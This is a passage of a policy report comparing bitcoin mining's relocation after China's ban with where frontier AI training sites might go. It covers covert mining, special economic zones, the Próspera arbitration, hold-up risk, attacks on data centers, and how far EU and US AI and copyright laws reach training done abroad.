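Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power, or hashrate, and shares out the rewards. Four pools gave Cambridge data on where their members' machines were connecting from. These pools covered 44 percent of the world's hashrate in August 2021 (The Block, *Latest data shows the US now leads with 35% of Bitcoin’s hash*, 2021). But a miner can appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there. Ireland and Germany together had more than 9 percent of reported mining that month, though *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021)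 found little or no evidence of real growth in either.

The reported hashrate of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. The figure jumped to 30 EH/s in September 2021, and nobody could easily have built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many miners had kept operating in China behind foreign IP addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If so, some of the growth that the August map showed in other countries was actually mining in China.

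Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear, so it does not have this problem. It fell 38 percent in June 2021, which means many machines did switch off. It reached a low of 57 EH/s on June 27 and was back to 194 EH/s by December 21.

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains why a ban in one country tends to move mining instead of ending it. Bitcoin pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines compete for them. When machines in China stopped, each machine elsewhere earned more, so owners had a reason to install more of them until profits fell back. The idle machines were also easy to ship and needed few staff.

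The United States gained the most. Its reported hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, though some of the increase came from new equipment that had never been in China. The Cambridge center cites cheap power, available hosting space and favorable state laws as reasons for the growth. Much of the industry therefore ended up in a rich country with working courts and regulators.

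Iran subsidized electricity and used mining to earn money despite sanctions, but it did not become a refuge for displaced miners. It ordered miners to shut down during power shortages in 2021, and its reported hashrate had almost vanished by January 2022. Luxor later put Iran's hashrate at about 9 EH/s. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that it fell to about 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 disrupted the power grid.

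### Shortages and second moves

After China banned crypto mining, trucks carried mining machines from China into Kazakhstan. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, interviewed a sales manager in Kazakhstan whose company had just built a 180-megawatt mine. After the ban, he received dozens of calls a day from people in China who wanted space for their machines.

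Kazakhstan's electricity use rose 8 percent in 2021, instead of the usual 1 to 2 percent. Demand was about 1,500 megawatts higher than the year before. New Carlisle alone would need more than four-fifths of that increase at peak. Old power lines could not carry enough electricity from the coal plants in the north to the south, and on January 25, 2022, southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power for about twelve hours. The grid was already in poor condition, and the miners made it worse.

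The government raised taxes on mining and sent police to shut down mines. By mid-March it had announced the closure of 106 mines. Owners had closed 55 of them voluntarily, and the authorities had forced the other 51 to close as illegal, typically because they were using stolen or undeclared electricity.

Miners who declared their operations did not necessarily do better than those who hid them. One owner of small mines told Estecahandy that she had declared them and paid the special charges, but police then came with the electricity company and told her to stop. One officer laughed and said they had found her because she had declared them. Undeclared mines she knew of kept running. A register of AI data centers could discourage honest reporting in the same way if officials used it mainly to find easy targets.

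Before April 2023, some owners of crypto mines in Kazakhstan registered the parent company in a low-tax country and paid no Kazakh tax. Since then, Kazakh law has required a license for each mine and its machines. Miners must also send at least 55 percent of their coins through services in the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own English-style law, which makes the coins easier to trace and tax.

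Many miners left Kazakhstan or gave up. By July 2022 fewer than half of the 330 registered mining companies were operating. Kazakhstan's hashrate fell from a peak of 27 EH/s in October 2021 to about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, while the world total grew roughly fivefold after January 2022. Mining grew instead in Ethiopia and Paraguay, which have cheap hydropower. Ethiopia then froze new mining permits in 2025, and Norway came to oppose new mines the same year.

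### The covert return to China

Miners who stayed in China used off-grid electricity and many small, scattered sites. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported Luxor's estimate that China had about 145 EH/s of mining capacity, or 14 percent of the world total, along with rumors of police raids. A crackdown in Xinjiang that December took about 13 percent of Chinese capacity offline, but Philpot thinks operators mostly relocated. In mid-2026, Luxor still estimated China's capacity at 115 EH/s.

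Bitcoin mining worldwide was using about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. If mining machines in China are about as efficient as the average, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, more than twice the IT power of New Carlisle. That much electricity is hard to hide, so some local officials and power companies probably know about the machines.

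A ban may also leave out the government itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose, apparently because the state does most of the mining there.

### Mining in free zones

In 2015 the Georgian government sold the crypto mining company Bitfury 18.5 hectares on the edge of Tbilisi for one lari, less than a dollar. Bitfury had to invest $11.1 million within eight months and employ at least 20 people at its data center for two years. The government then declared most of the land a free industrial zone, which Bitfury ran.

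Companies in the zone paid no income, property or value-added tax. The value-added tax exemption was especially useful because it made electricity cheaper, and electricity was 90 to 95 percent of spending at Bitfury's data centers. *The material geographies of Bitfury in Georgia* (Wyeth, Rella and Atkins, 2023) argues that Bitfury had worked with the government to create these terms and had not simply found a loophole.

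The economy minister hoped that leading international companies would follow, but soon after the zone opened, Bitfury's data center was its only occupant, according to Georgia Today's *Tbilisi Free Zone as a Unique Business Environment*. A new company, Zoti Holding, bought the zone in 2023. Bitfury stayed as a tenant but had suspended mining. BM.GE's *Bitfury Sold Tbilisi FIZ* (2023) reports that in the first two months of that year, Bitfury used 99.6 percent less electricity in Georgia than a year earlier. The price of bitcoin had fallen by more than half since late 2021, so tax relief was probably no longer enough to make mining there worthwhile.

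Other miners used zones as cover. In Kazakhstan, investigators found illegal crypto mines in two special economic zones. One, in a former textile factory near Taraz, was billed at a reduced electricity rate because it was supposedly making clothes. Its backers allegedly paid up to $3,000 in bribes to employees of the power companies.

Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, passed a mining law in 2018 and publicized a state-backed mining zone the following year. RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom* explains that the attraction was free Russian gas, which fueled a large power station. The gas deliveries stopped in January 2025, when a transit agreement between Russia and Ukraine expired.

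### How a mine differs from a training site

| | Mining site | Frontier training site |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $1 million per megawatt at Bitfury's Georgian sites | About $38 million per megawatt at New Carlisle |
| Network | Machines work separately and need only a basic internet connection | Chips exchange data constantly over very fast links |
| Interruption | Machines can switch off at any time and lose only that period's earnings | A stop idles expensive chips, and the run resumes from its last saved state |
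| Building time | Often months, sometimes using shipping containers | Usually a year or more, plus any wait for power |
| Staff | At least 20 required at a 40-megawatt site in Tbilisi | Few for its cost, but including network and cooling specialists |
| Resale | Bitcoin machines are useful only for mining | Chips suit many kinds of AI work, but reselling them abroad may need a US license |

The cost of the Georgian sites comes from Bitfury's 2018 accounts, which valued its property and equipment there at $53 million. The sites cost more than that to build, because accounting values fall as machines age, but the gap between the two kinds of site is still very large.

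Hiding is much harder for a frontier developer than for a crypto miner. A miner can split 100 megawatts among a hundred buildings without losing much, because the machines don't need to communicate with one another. A developer that did this would have to train over slow connections between the buildings. Better methods for training across many sites would make it easier for developers to hide as miners did in China.

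Resale is the only way in which AI chips may be more mobile than bitcoin machines. China's ban also covered Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then mined mainly with graphics chips, the same broad type that many AI developers use. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared how evenly mining was spread among participants in each network. Bitcoin mining became more concentrated after the ban and took over six months to recover, while Ethereum mining barely changed. They argue that owners of graphics chips could sell them or put them to other uses, whereas bitcoin machines had to move or sit idle.

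This evidence is suggestive at best. The paper uses an estimate that about 75 percent of bitcoin mining was in China before the ban, compared with 25 percent of Ethereum mining. It includes an adjustment for this difference, but two networks are too few to separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of having more machines in China.

Where owners install new machines may matter more than whether they resell old ones. Bitcoin machines last two to five years, so owners regularly decide where to put the next batch. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so a government that drives away developers might keep its existing data centers for a while but lose the next generation of chips. A ban would push AI computing abroad less automatically than it does mining, because it would not directly raise what a training run earns in another country.

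A host government could also turn against a frontier compute site as quickly as Kazakhstan turned against crypto mining. Kazakhstan went from welcoming Chinese mining machines to closing mines in less than a year. A frontier site could put a similar strain on a small country's grid, and its owner could not move it out by truck if the government turned hostile.

### Turning mines into AI data centers

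Mining companies already have the land and grid connections that AI developers need. Hut 8, an American miner, had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Core Scientific and TeraWulf have also signed multibillion-dollar AI deals.

In June 2024 Core Scientific agreed to its first large conversion, adapting several mining sites to supply about 200 megawatts to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave would pay for the work and later deduct about $300 million from its hosting fees. That comes to about $1.5 million per megawatt, not including the chips.

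Converting a crypto mine into an AI data center is expensive because AI servers need better cooling, faster networks and a more reliable power supply than mining machines, which can run in a basic building. Some mining sites also lack the necessary fiber connections or water. In a preliminary Cambridge survey, only about 10 percent of miners had allocated any of their power to AI, and the rest most often named capital cost as the obstacle.

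Converting crypto mines into AI data centers can also make it harder for a government to reduce demand on the grid when electricity is short. Miners can switch off almost instantly, which Luxor's chief operating officer says AI data centers cannot yet do.

The Gulf states trying to attract AI companies already have a lot of crypto mining. Luxor estimates 28 EH/s in the United Arab Emirates and 26 EH/s in Oman, or very roughly half a gigawatt each at average efficiency, and some of Oman's mines are in the Salalah Free Zone. This power is spread over several sites, so a developer could not take it over for one large cluster. But a zone with a big mine could offer a grid connection sooner than an empty one.

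## Could a charter city host a frontier training site?

None of today's charter cities could host a frontier training site. A site needs as much electricity as a large city and tens of billions of dollars of equipment, while the company behind Próspera, the best-known charter city, has raised about $166 million. A developer could bring its own money and build its own power station, but it would then depend on the host government to keep its promises for years. Honduras repealed Próspera's legal basis in 2022, less than five years after approving the zone. A zone in a rich and stable country would avoid most of these problems but could still be attacked, as when Iranian drones damaged three data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

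### What a one-gigawatt site needs

A site with one gigawatt of IT power would be slightly smaller than New Carlisle. The table compares the site's needs with conditions at Próspera, which is mostly on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The site's figures come largely from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) and its model of a typical American site. Próspera's finances and hiring rule come from Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's main filing in its case against Honduras.

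| | One-gigawatt site | Próspera |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 megawatts for the chips, plus roughly 140 to 400 for cooling and other overheads | About 28 megawatts at Roatán's main power plant |
| Capital | About $44 billion, including $30 billion of computing hardware | $166 million raised |
| Chips | About 3,600 racks of Nvidia's newest systems | Everything has to arrive by sea or air |
| Network | Very fast links between chips, and fiber to the outside | Any fiber off the island has to run undersea |
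| Cooling | Large chillers or cooling towers | Hot, humid weather all year |
| Staff | Specialists in power, cooling and networks | By law, 90 percent of workers had to be Honduran |
| Construction | 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power | No comparable project |

The broker Bernstein put the capital cost of a data center at $35 billion per gigawatt in late 2025, while Nvidia put it at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newest chips, including 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, all the money Próspera has raised would pay for about four megawatts. Although the developer would pay for its own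 chips, the zone could not afford the port, roads and power lines.

Cheap land, labor and electricity would give a charter city only a limited advantage, because computing hardware makes up most of the cost of a training site and sells for similar prices everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year in total, with the cost of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. On the same assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year.

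A year's delay can cost a data center more than doubled electricity prices or lost tax breaks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, the data center was worth about $10 billion, and opening it a year late cost $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million, losing the usual state tax breaks $338 million, and extra cooling in a hot climate $60 million. These results depend on guesses about future chip rental prices, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

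By one estimate, a large developer needs about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out early planning and land permits, the steps a zone could most easily speed up. But some places without special zones already issue permits quickly. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first gas turbine permit within two weeks of applying.

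A zone can approve a power station quickly, but it cannot shorten the wait for equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive and that GE Vernova, one of the main makers, is sold out through 2028. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America. On-site turbines can power a data center of a few hundred megawatts, but powering a gigawatt this way is difficult.

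Honduras would struggle to supply the power even on the mainland. The whole country uses about 2,000 megawatts at peak, so the site would raise national demand by more than half. Honduras produces no natural gas, so ships would have to bring the fuel. Other charter cities have similar problems. Itana is a project near Lagos, and Nigeria's grid often supplies only 4,000 to 5,000 megawatts to more than 200 million people.

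Epoch AI finds that the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Próspera and the fifty-year guarantee

Honduras was the first country to pass a law for charter cities along the lines Romer proposed. Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow them, but the Supreme Court struck down the amendment in October 2012. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, all of whom had opposed the plan. In January 2013 it passed a revised amendment creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is strongly critical of the zones, calls the dismissals a technical coup.

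A ZEDE could have its own regulations, taxes, courts and police, though a government-appointed committee approved its charter and bylaws. Próspera let a firm in a regulated industry choose the rules of one of several dozen countries, or propose its own rules for the zone to approve. Medical companies came to offer treatments that American regulators had not approved. An AI developer might have used the same system to propose its own safety rules.

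Honduras certified Próspera in December 2017. The company planned to earn money by selling land and charging residents and businesses for government services. According to Tercera Información, its backers include Silicon Valley funds led by people such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Investors wanted a promise that the rules would last. The fifty-year guarantee depends on several documents:

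1. Under the ZEDE law, investors would keep their rights after a repeal for the period in their stability agreements, with a transition of at least ten years.
2. Honduras later signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the ZEDE rules for fifty years.
3. The ZEDE law and a trade agreement with the United States, CAFTA-DR, both contain most-favored-nation clauses, which entitle an investor to the best treatment Honduras has promised anyone else. The company argues that these clauses give it the fifty years promised to Kuwaitis.
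4. In March 2021 the company also signed its own stability agreement with Honduras.

### The repeal and the arbitration

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law and to remove the zones from the constitution. The constitutional change needed a second vote in the next annual session, which never took place, so for a time the constitution still allowed the zones even though Congress had repealed the law governing them.

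That December, the company filed a claim against Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where investors can sue governments. It sought nearly $10.8 billion, about a third of what Honduras produces in a year. Honduras began to leave ICSID in February 2024 (Reuters, 2024), and its membership ended that August. The case continued because a country that leaves ICSID remains bound by any consent to arbitration it has already given.

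On September 20, 2024, the Supreme Court of Honduras ruled that the ZEDE rules were unconstitutional and had been invalid from the start. The court acknowledged that this retroactive effect had no precedent in the country.

The claim is now much smaller, though some accounts, including IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), still give the old figure. In its October 2025 filing, the company asked the tribunal to restore its rights or award it $1.63 billion. Its experts estimated that its businesses would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and were actually worth $63.7 million. The filing still mentions $10.6 billion, but as the average value of the business plan if the company had been able to carry it out. The lower claim is still nearly ten times what the company raised.

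Nasry Asfura succeeded Castro in January 2026 and signed the ICSID convention again on March 6. He said membership would give investors the predictability they require, according to ICSID (2026). Civil society and Indigenous groups objected that ICSID tribunals put foreign capital ahead of local rights. Honduras's membership resumed on August 16, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

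The dispute has continued since Honduras rejoined ICSID, and the tribunal has not yet ruled on the main claim. On January 7, 2026, in the last weeks of Castro's presidency, Honduras had asked the tribunal to decide first whether it could hear the case. Honduras argued that its essential security interests were at stake and that Próspera was never lawfully established. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated March 19, the tribunal refused because these questions overlapped too much with the rest of the dispute. In May it invited outside groups to apply to make submissions, with a deadline in July.

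Próspera is still operating, and El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it in June as consolidating its hold on Roatán, but its legal position is poor. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) calls the special zones "legally void". In September the attorney general's office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by proposing talks with the government (El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026)). In October Tercera Información reported a new push for private zones and protests against them.

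### Who broke faith with whom

The company argues that Honduras invited its founders to invest, promised them stability and changed the rules after they had spent their money. The Supreme Court had upheld the ZEDE rules three times before Castro's allies filled it with new judges. The company also says the zone has created thousands of jobs and that 40 percent of the neighboring village of Crawfish Rock depends on it.

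Opponents reply that no government had the right to give foreign investors their own courts, taxes and police on Honduran soil. A fifty-year guarantee would bind about twelve presidents, each serving a four-year term. Opponents also question how the zones began. Juan Orlando Hernández led Congress when it dismissed the judges, and he later became president. In 2024 an American court sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, but President Trump pardoned him the following year.

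The two sides also disagree about public opinion. The company cites a poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. Other issues mattered more to them, but they may still have disliked the zones. The earlier charter city plan drew more than fifty legal challenges, and the vote for repeal was unanimous.

Each side accuses the other of packing the Supreme Court, and both accusations have some basis. The court upheld the zones after Congress removed the judges most opposed to them, and struck the zones down after a new Congress chose new judges. An AI developer relying on a similar guarantee would have to consider who might control the courts in ten years.

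### The hold-up problem

A developer can make several hosts compete for the project before it builds. Afterward it has buildings, substations and perhaps a power plant that it cannot move, so the host can demand better terms. The host might raise taxes or electricity prices, or insist on using some of the chips itself. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The developer will give in as long as doing so costs less than leaving.

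Leaving a frontier site would be very expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a one-gigawatt site would lose almost $2 billion for each month without power. A host that controlled the grid connection could demand a large share of that revenue without seizing anything. The temptation would be greater in a small economy. A one-gigawatt site would cost more than Honduras's entire 2024 output of about $37 billion.

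The developer would have some leverage. An oil field can keep producing for decades after a government seizes it, but AI chips become outdated in about four years and need spare parts and skilled staff in the meantime. A host that seized the site could not expect anyone to supply it with newer chips. This gives a government that plans for the long term a good reason to keep its promises, but one facing a budget crisis or an election may put short-term gains first.

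The same leverage makes a zone less attractive to a developer that wants to avoid oversight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has sunk capital in its territory. A host with no AI rules could introduce some after the developer had finished building.

Arbitration offers limited protection. Próspera has received nothing four years after filing its claim. At a 6 percent discount rate, an award for the full value of a developer's site would be worth only 63 percent of that value if the host paid it eight years later without interest. Tribunals usually add interest, but the developer's competitors would be many models ahead by then. Courts in other countries also protect much of a government's property from creditors.

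An investor can also lose in arbitration, as a Mexican investor did in October 2026 when Honduras defeated a separate $460 million claim (Silva Santos 2026, *Honduras Wins Arbitration Over US$460 Million Claim*). A government that seized a frontier AI site could also argue that national security required it, and this argument would be much more plausible for such a site than for Próspera.

### A break-even example

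Suppose a developer is choosing between a one-gigawatt site in a zone and one in an ordinary location. The zone site is cheaper, but each year the developer has some chance of losing it. The values below are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved | $600 million a year | India's tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at over $500 million per 100 megawatts, scaled up and spread over twelve years at 6 percent |
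| Compliance cost saved | $100 million a year | A guess, equal to 500 staff at $200,000 each |
| Value of the lost site | $22 billion | Half the $44 billion cost, because the equipment would on average be half worn out |
| Cost of a year's delay while replacing it | $5.5 billion | The Carnegie estimate for 100 megawatts, scaled up |
| Arbitration | $5.5 billion recovered | A guess that the claim is worth a quarter of the lost site |

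The developer saves $0.7 billion in each year it keeps the site. Losing the site costs it $22 billion plus $5.5 billion, but it recovers $5.5 billion through arbitration, for a net loss of $22 billion. The zone breaks even when the yearly chance of loss multiplied by $22 billion equals $0.7 billion, which is a chance of about 3.2 percent a year, or about 32 percent over twelve years. If the risk is higher than that, the ordinary site is the better choice.

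The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Arbitration recovers nothing | 2.5% |
| The ordinary site already gets typical American state tax breaks | 1.4% |
| The developer gets all its chips out before losing the site | 6.5% |
| The zone opens the site a year sooner | 6.2% |
| The zone opens the site a year later | 0.2% |

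Speed also has a large effect. A zone that saved a year could be nearly twice as risky and still break even, while a year's delay would cancel almost the whole saving. A remote zone that first had to build a port and a power station could easily be delayed by a year.

Honduras ended two charter city programs in the thirteen years after 2011, which suggests a yearly risk well above 3 percent, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Próspera kept its site even after it lost its legal basis. A developer in that position would lose its tax break and might face new demands, but it could keep training.

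The example also assumes that oversight is a modest expense. If the developer's home government banned a training run, moving to a zone might save the whole project, so the developer could rationally accept a much higher risk. A risky zone therefore makes most sense for a developer that cannot legally build at home, provided its home government's laws do not apply to it in the zone.

### Drones, storms and theft

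On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power. The failures affected about 60 of its services (The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

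Amazon divides its Emirati data centers into three groups so that one can take over if another fails, but the strikes knocked out two of the three. A frontier training site has even less of this protection, because its chips have to work together in one place. The developer could store copies of a half-trained model elsewhere, but it would need another enormous cluster to continue training.

Iran's military has also publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, fully insuring a $44 billion site would cost $2.2 billion, about three times the yearly saving in the example, and insurers might not offer that much cover.

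A charter city far from any war would face other dangers. Roatán is in a hurricane zone, and Hurricane Mitch devastated the neighboring island of Guanaja in 1998. Próspera's first technical secretary, its most senior official, resigned after an assassination attempt, according to the company. A frontier model would also attract foreign intelligence services, and a small zone has no counterintelligence service to stop them from stealing it.

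### A zone with a rich state behind it

Advocates of zones can fairly object that Honduras is a bad example. Abu Dhabi has money, power stations and a long record of hosting foreign companies. Before accounting for the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the Emirates first of ten countries and valued a site there at 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. Officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and a one-gigawatt site would use about 1 percent of that.

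A rich state also has less to gain from a hold-up because it needs the money less, and mistreating one company would scare off others. Its investment fund can buy a share of the site, so the state would lose money if the site stopped working. The Dubai International Financial Centre has kept its separate laws and courts since 2004, whereas Honduras repealed the ZEDE law after nine years.

These are good reasons to expect the Emirates to keep its promises, but they depend mostly on the rulers' interests. Few independent institutions could stop the rulers from changing their minds. HavenCo had the same problem when Sealand's ruling family took it over. War is the other large risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site in the Emirates would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one if the conflict delayed construction by six months and moderately raised building and insurance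 costs. In a longer war, the Emirates would fall to sixth place.

A training site would also be hard to hide from a rich host, which would know about any site that needed its utilities and could pay experts to inspect it. Other governments would have influence over such a host. The Gulf states, for example, rely on agreements with the United States for advanced chips.

A developer that mainly wants speed and a dependable host may not need a zone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say American developers already engage in "jurisdictional arbitrage" by choosing states that welcome data centers. Texas offers quick permits, and investors there can rely on American courts.

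## Which AI laws can a developer avoid by training elsewhere?

A developer can avoid very few AI laws by training elsewhere if it still wants to sell the model in Europe or the United States. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, and the new American state laws depend mainly on who the developer is or where people use the model. Copyright law, however, depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images had to drop its main claim against Stability AI in London because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. There is a larger gap in the law for models that a developer trains in a zone and never sells.

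### What triggers each law

| Law | Trigger | Does moving the training run change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" | No, if the developer still sells in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Being "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | No for a company based in California; doubtful reach over one with no link to the state |
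| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | A frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" | Only if nobody develops or uses the model in New York afterward |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 1, 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Not by itself, since the developer is still the same company |

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A company outside the EU that sells one there has to appoint a representative in the EU, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, wherever the chips are, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company then has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

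Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can do both without access to the zone where the model was trained. However, the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an accident during training. A developer planning to sell in Europe must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's systemic-risk threshold, which may be before training ends.

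SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A site with New Carlisle's computing power could pass that in about four days if its chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The California definition does not specify where the training must happen, so a San Francisco company that trained a model in Oman would still be covered. Creating a new subsidiary would not help much, because the revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue. The law would be harder to apply to a foreign company that does no business in California, because California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not govern conduct elsewhere, and the state would have little of the company's property to seize.

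Of the four laws, only New York's can apply because of where a model was developed. Moving a training run from Albany to Abu Dhabi removes that reason for the law to apply, but selling the model to even one bank in Manhattan makes it apply again. Illinois's law adds an annual independent audit from 2028. An auditor may need to see records or equipment in the zone. If the host refused entry, the audit could be less useful, but the developer would still be required to have one.

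### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Some laws depend on where the training happens, including those that require building and pollution permits. Copyright law is the most important of these for AI developers. Each country's copyright law covers copying done in that country, and a company usually copies books or pictures onto its servers to train a model on them.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the English company Stability AI in London for using millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. The first version came out of work by researchers at German universities, who used a cluster of Amazon's chips remotely through Stability, according to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Complete Music Update, a music industry news service, reports that the training took place in the United States, where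 Stability would argue that it was "fair use", an American defense with no British equivalent.

Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. Stability is an English company, but that did not help Getty, because copyright law depends on where the copying takes place, and Stability had rented chips in another country. The case also shows that a developer can train abroad without relocating its company or staff.

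Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was an imported "infringing copy", which British law bans dealing in. The term can include an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls this argument a novel attempt to get around the territorial limits of copyright. If the argument had succeeded, any generative model trained on unlicensed material could have infringed copyright once someone downloaded it in Britain.

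The judge rejected the argument in November 2025. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers it learned in training, did not store any of Getty's pictures. As the law firm Sidley (2025) explains, using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into an infringing copy. Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim, regardless of where the model was trained, because some versions had produced images with Getty watermarks for users in the UK.

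In December, the High Court in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, but the judge had the order record that Getty had given them up so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. The court also gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* confirms that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

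A win for Getty there would give British copyright law a market trigger, a little like the AI Act's. The law might still not reach a developer that kept its weights on servers abroad and sold access over a network, since the developer could argue that it had imported nothing. Courts also disagree about whether models contain copies. A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as copying. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a "stark conflict" between territorial copyright and AI that works across borders, and calls for international cooperation.

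### How the EU tries to reach training abroad

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't opted out. The AI Act treats AI training as a form of data mining, and anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for respecting those opt-outs and the rest of EU copyright law. The Act's preamble applies this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts underpinning the training" take place. The stated aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

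The EU AI Act does not make copying in a foreign zone an infringement of European copyright. Its preamble can help courts interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself, and the main text only requires developers to have a copyright policy, a requirement the Commission enforces. A photographer whose pictures a company used in the zone would learn something from the published summary of training data, but would gain no new right to sue over the training.

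Copyright owners may do better by suing over what a model produces. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when answers from Gemini, its AI model, infringe copyright. Such a lawsuit would not depend on where Google trained Gemini.

In September 2024 Semafor reported that Courtney Powell, chief operating officer of the venture capital firm 500 Global, had heard a fellow investor suggest a special economic zone in the Gulf for training AI, where copyright would not exist. Powell did not endorse the idea, and there was no indication that the Emirates' leaders would consider it.

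Such a zone would protect a developer against a claim like Getty's, but it would cause trouble for hosts like Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which belong to the World Trade Organization and so must protect copyright, including in their zones. Developers have easier choices in Japan and Singapore, where broad copyright exceptions for data analysis cover a lot of commercial AI training, and in the United States, where a company can at least argue fair use.

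### Two models trained in the same zone

Suppose a company with well over $500 million in annual revenue is based in a zone's host state and trains two models there, using more than 10^26 operations for each. It sells the first model in Europe and New York. Only its own staff in the zone use the second, mostly for AI research.

| | Model it sells | Model it keeps |
|---|---|---|
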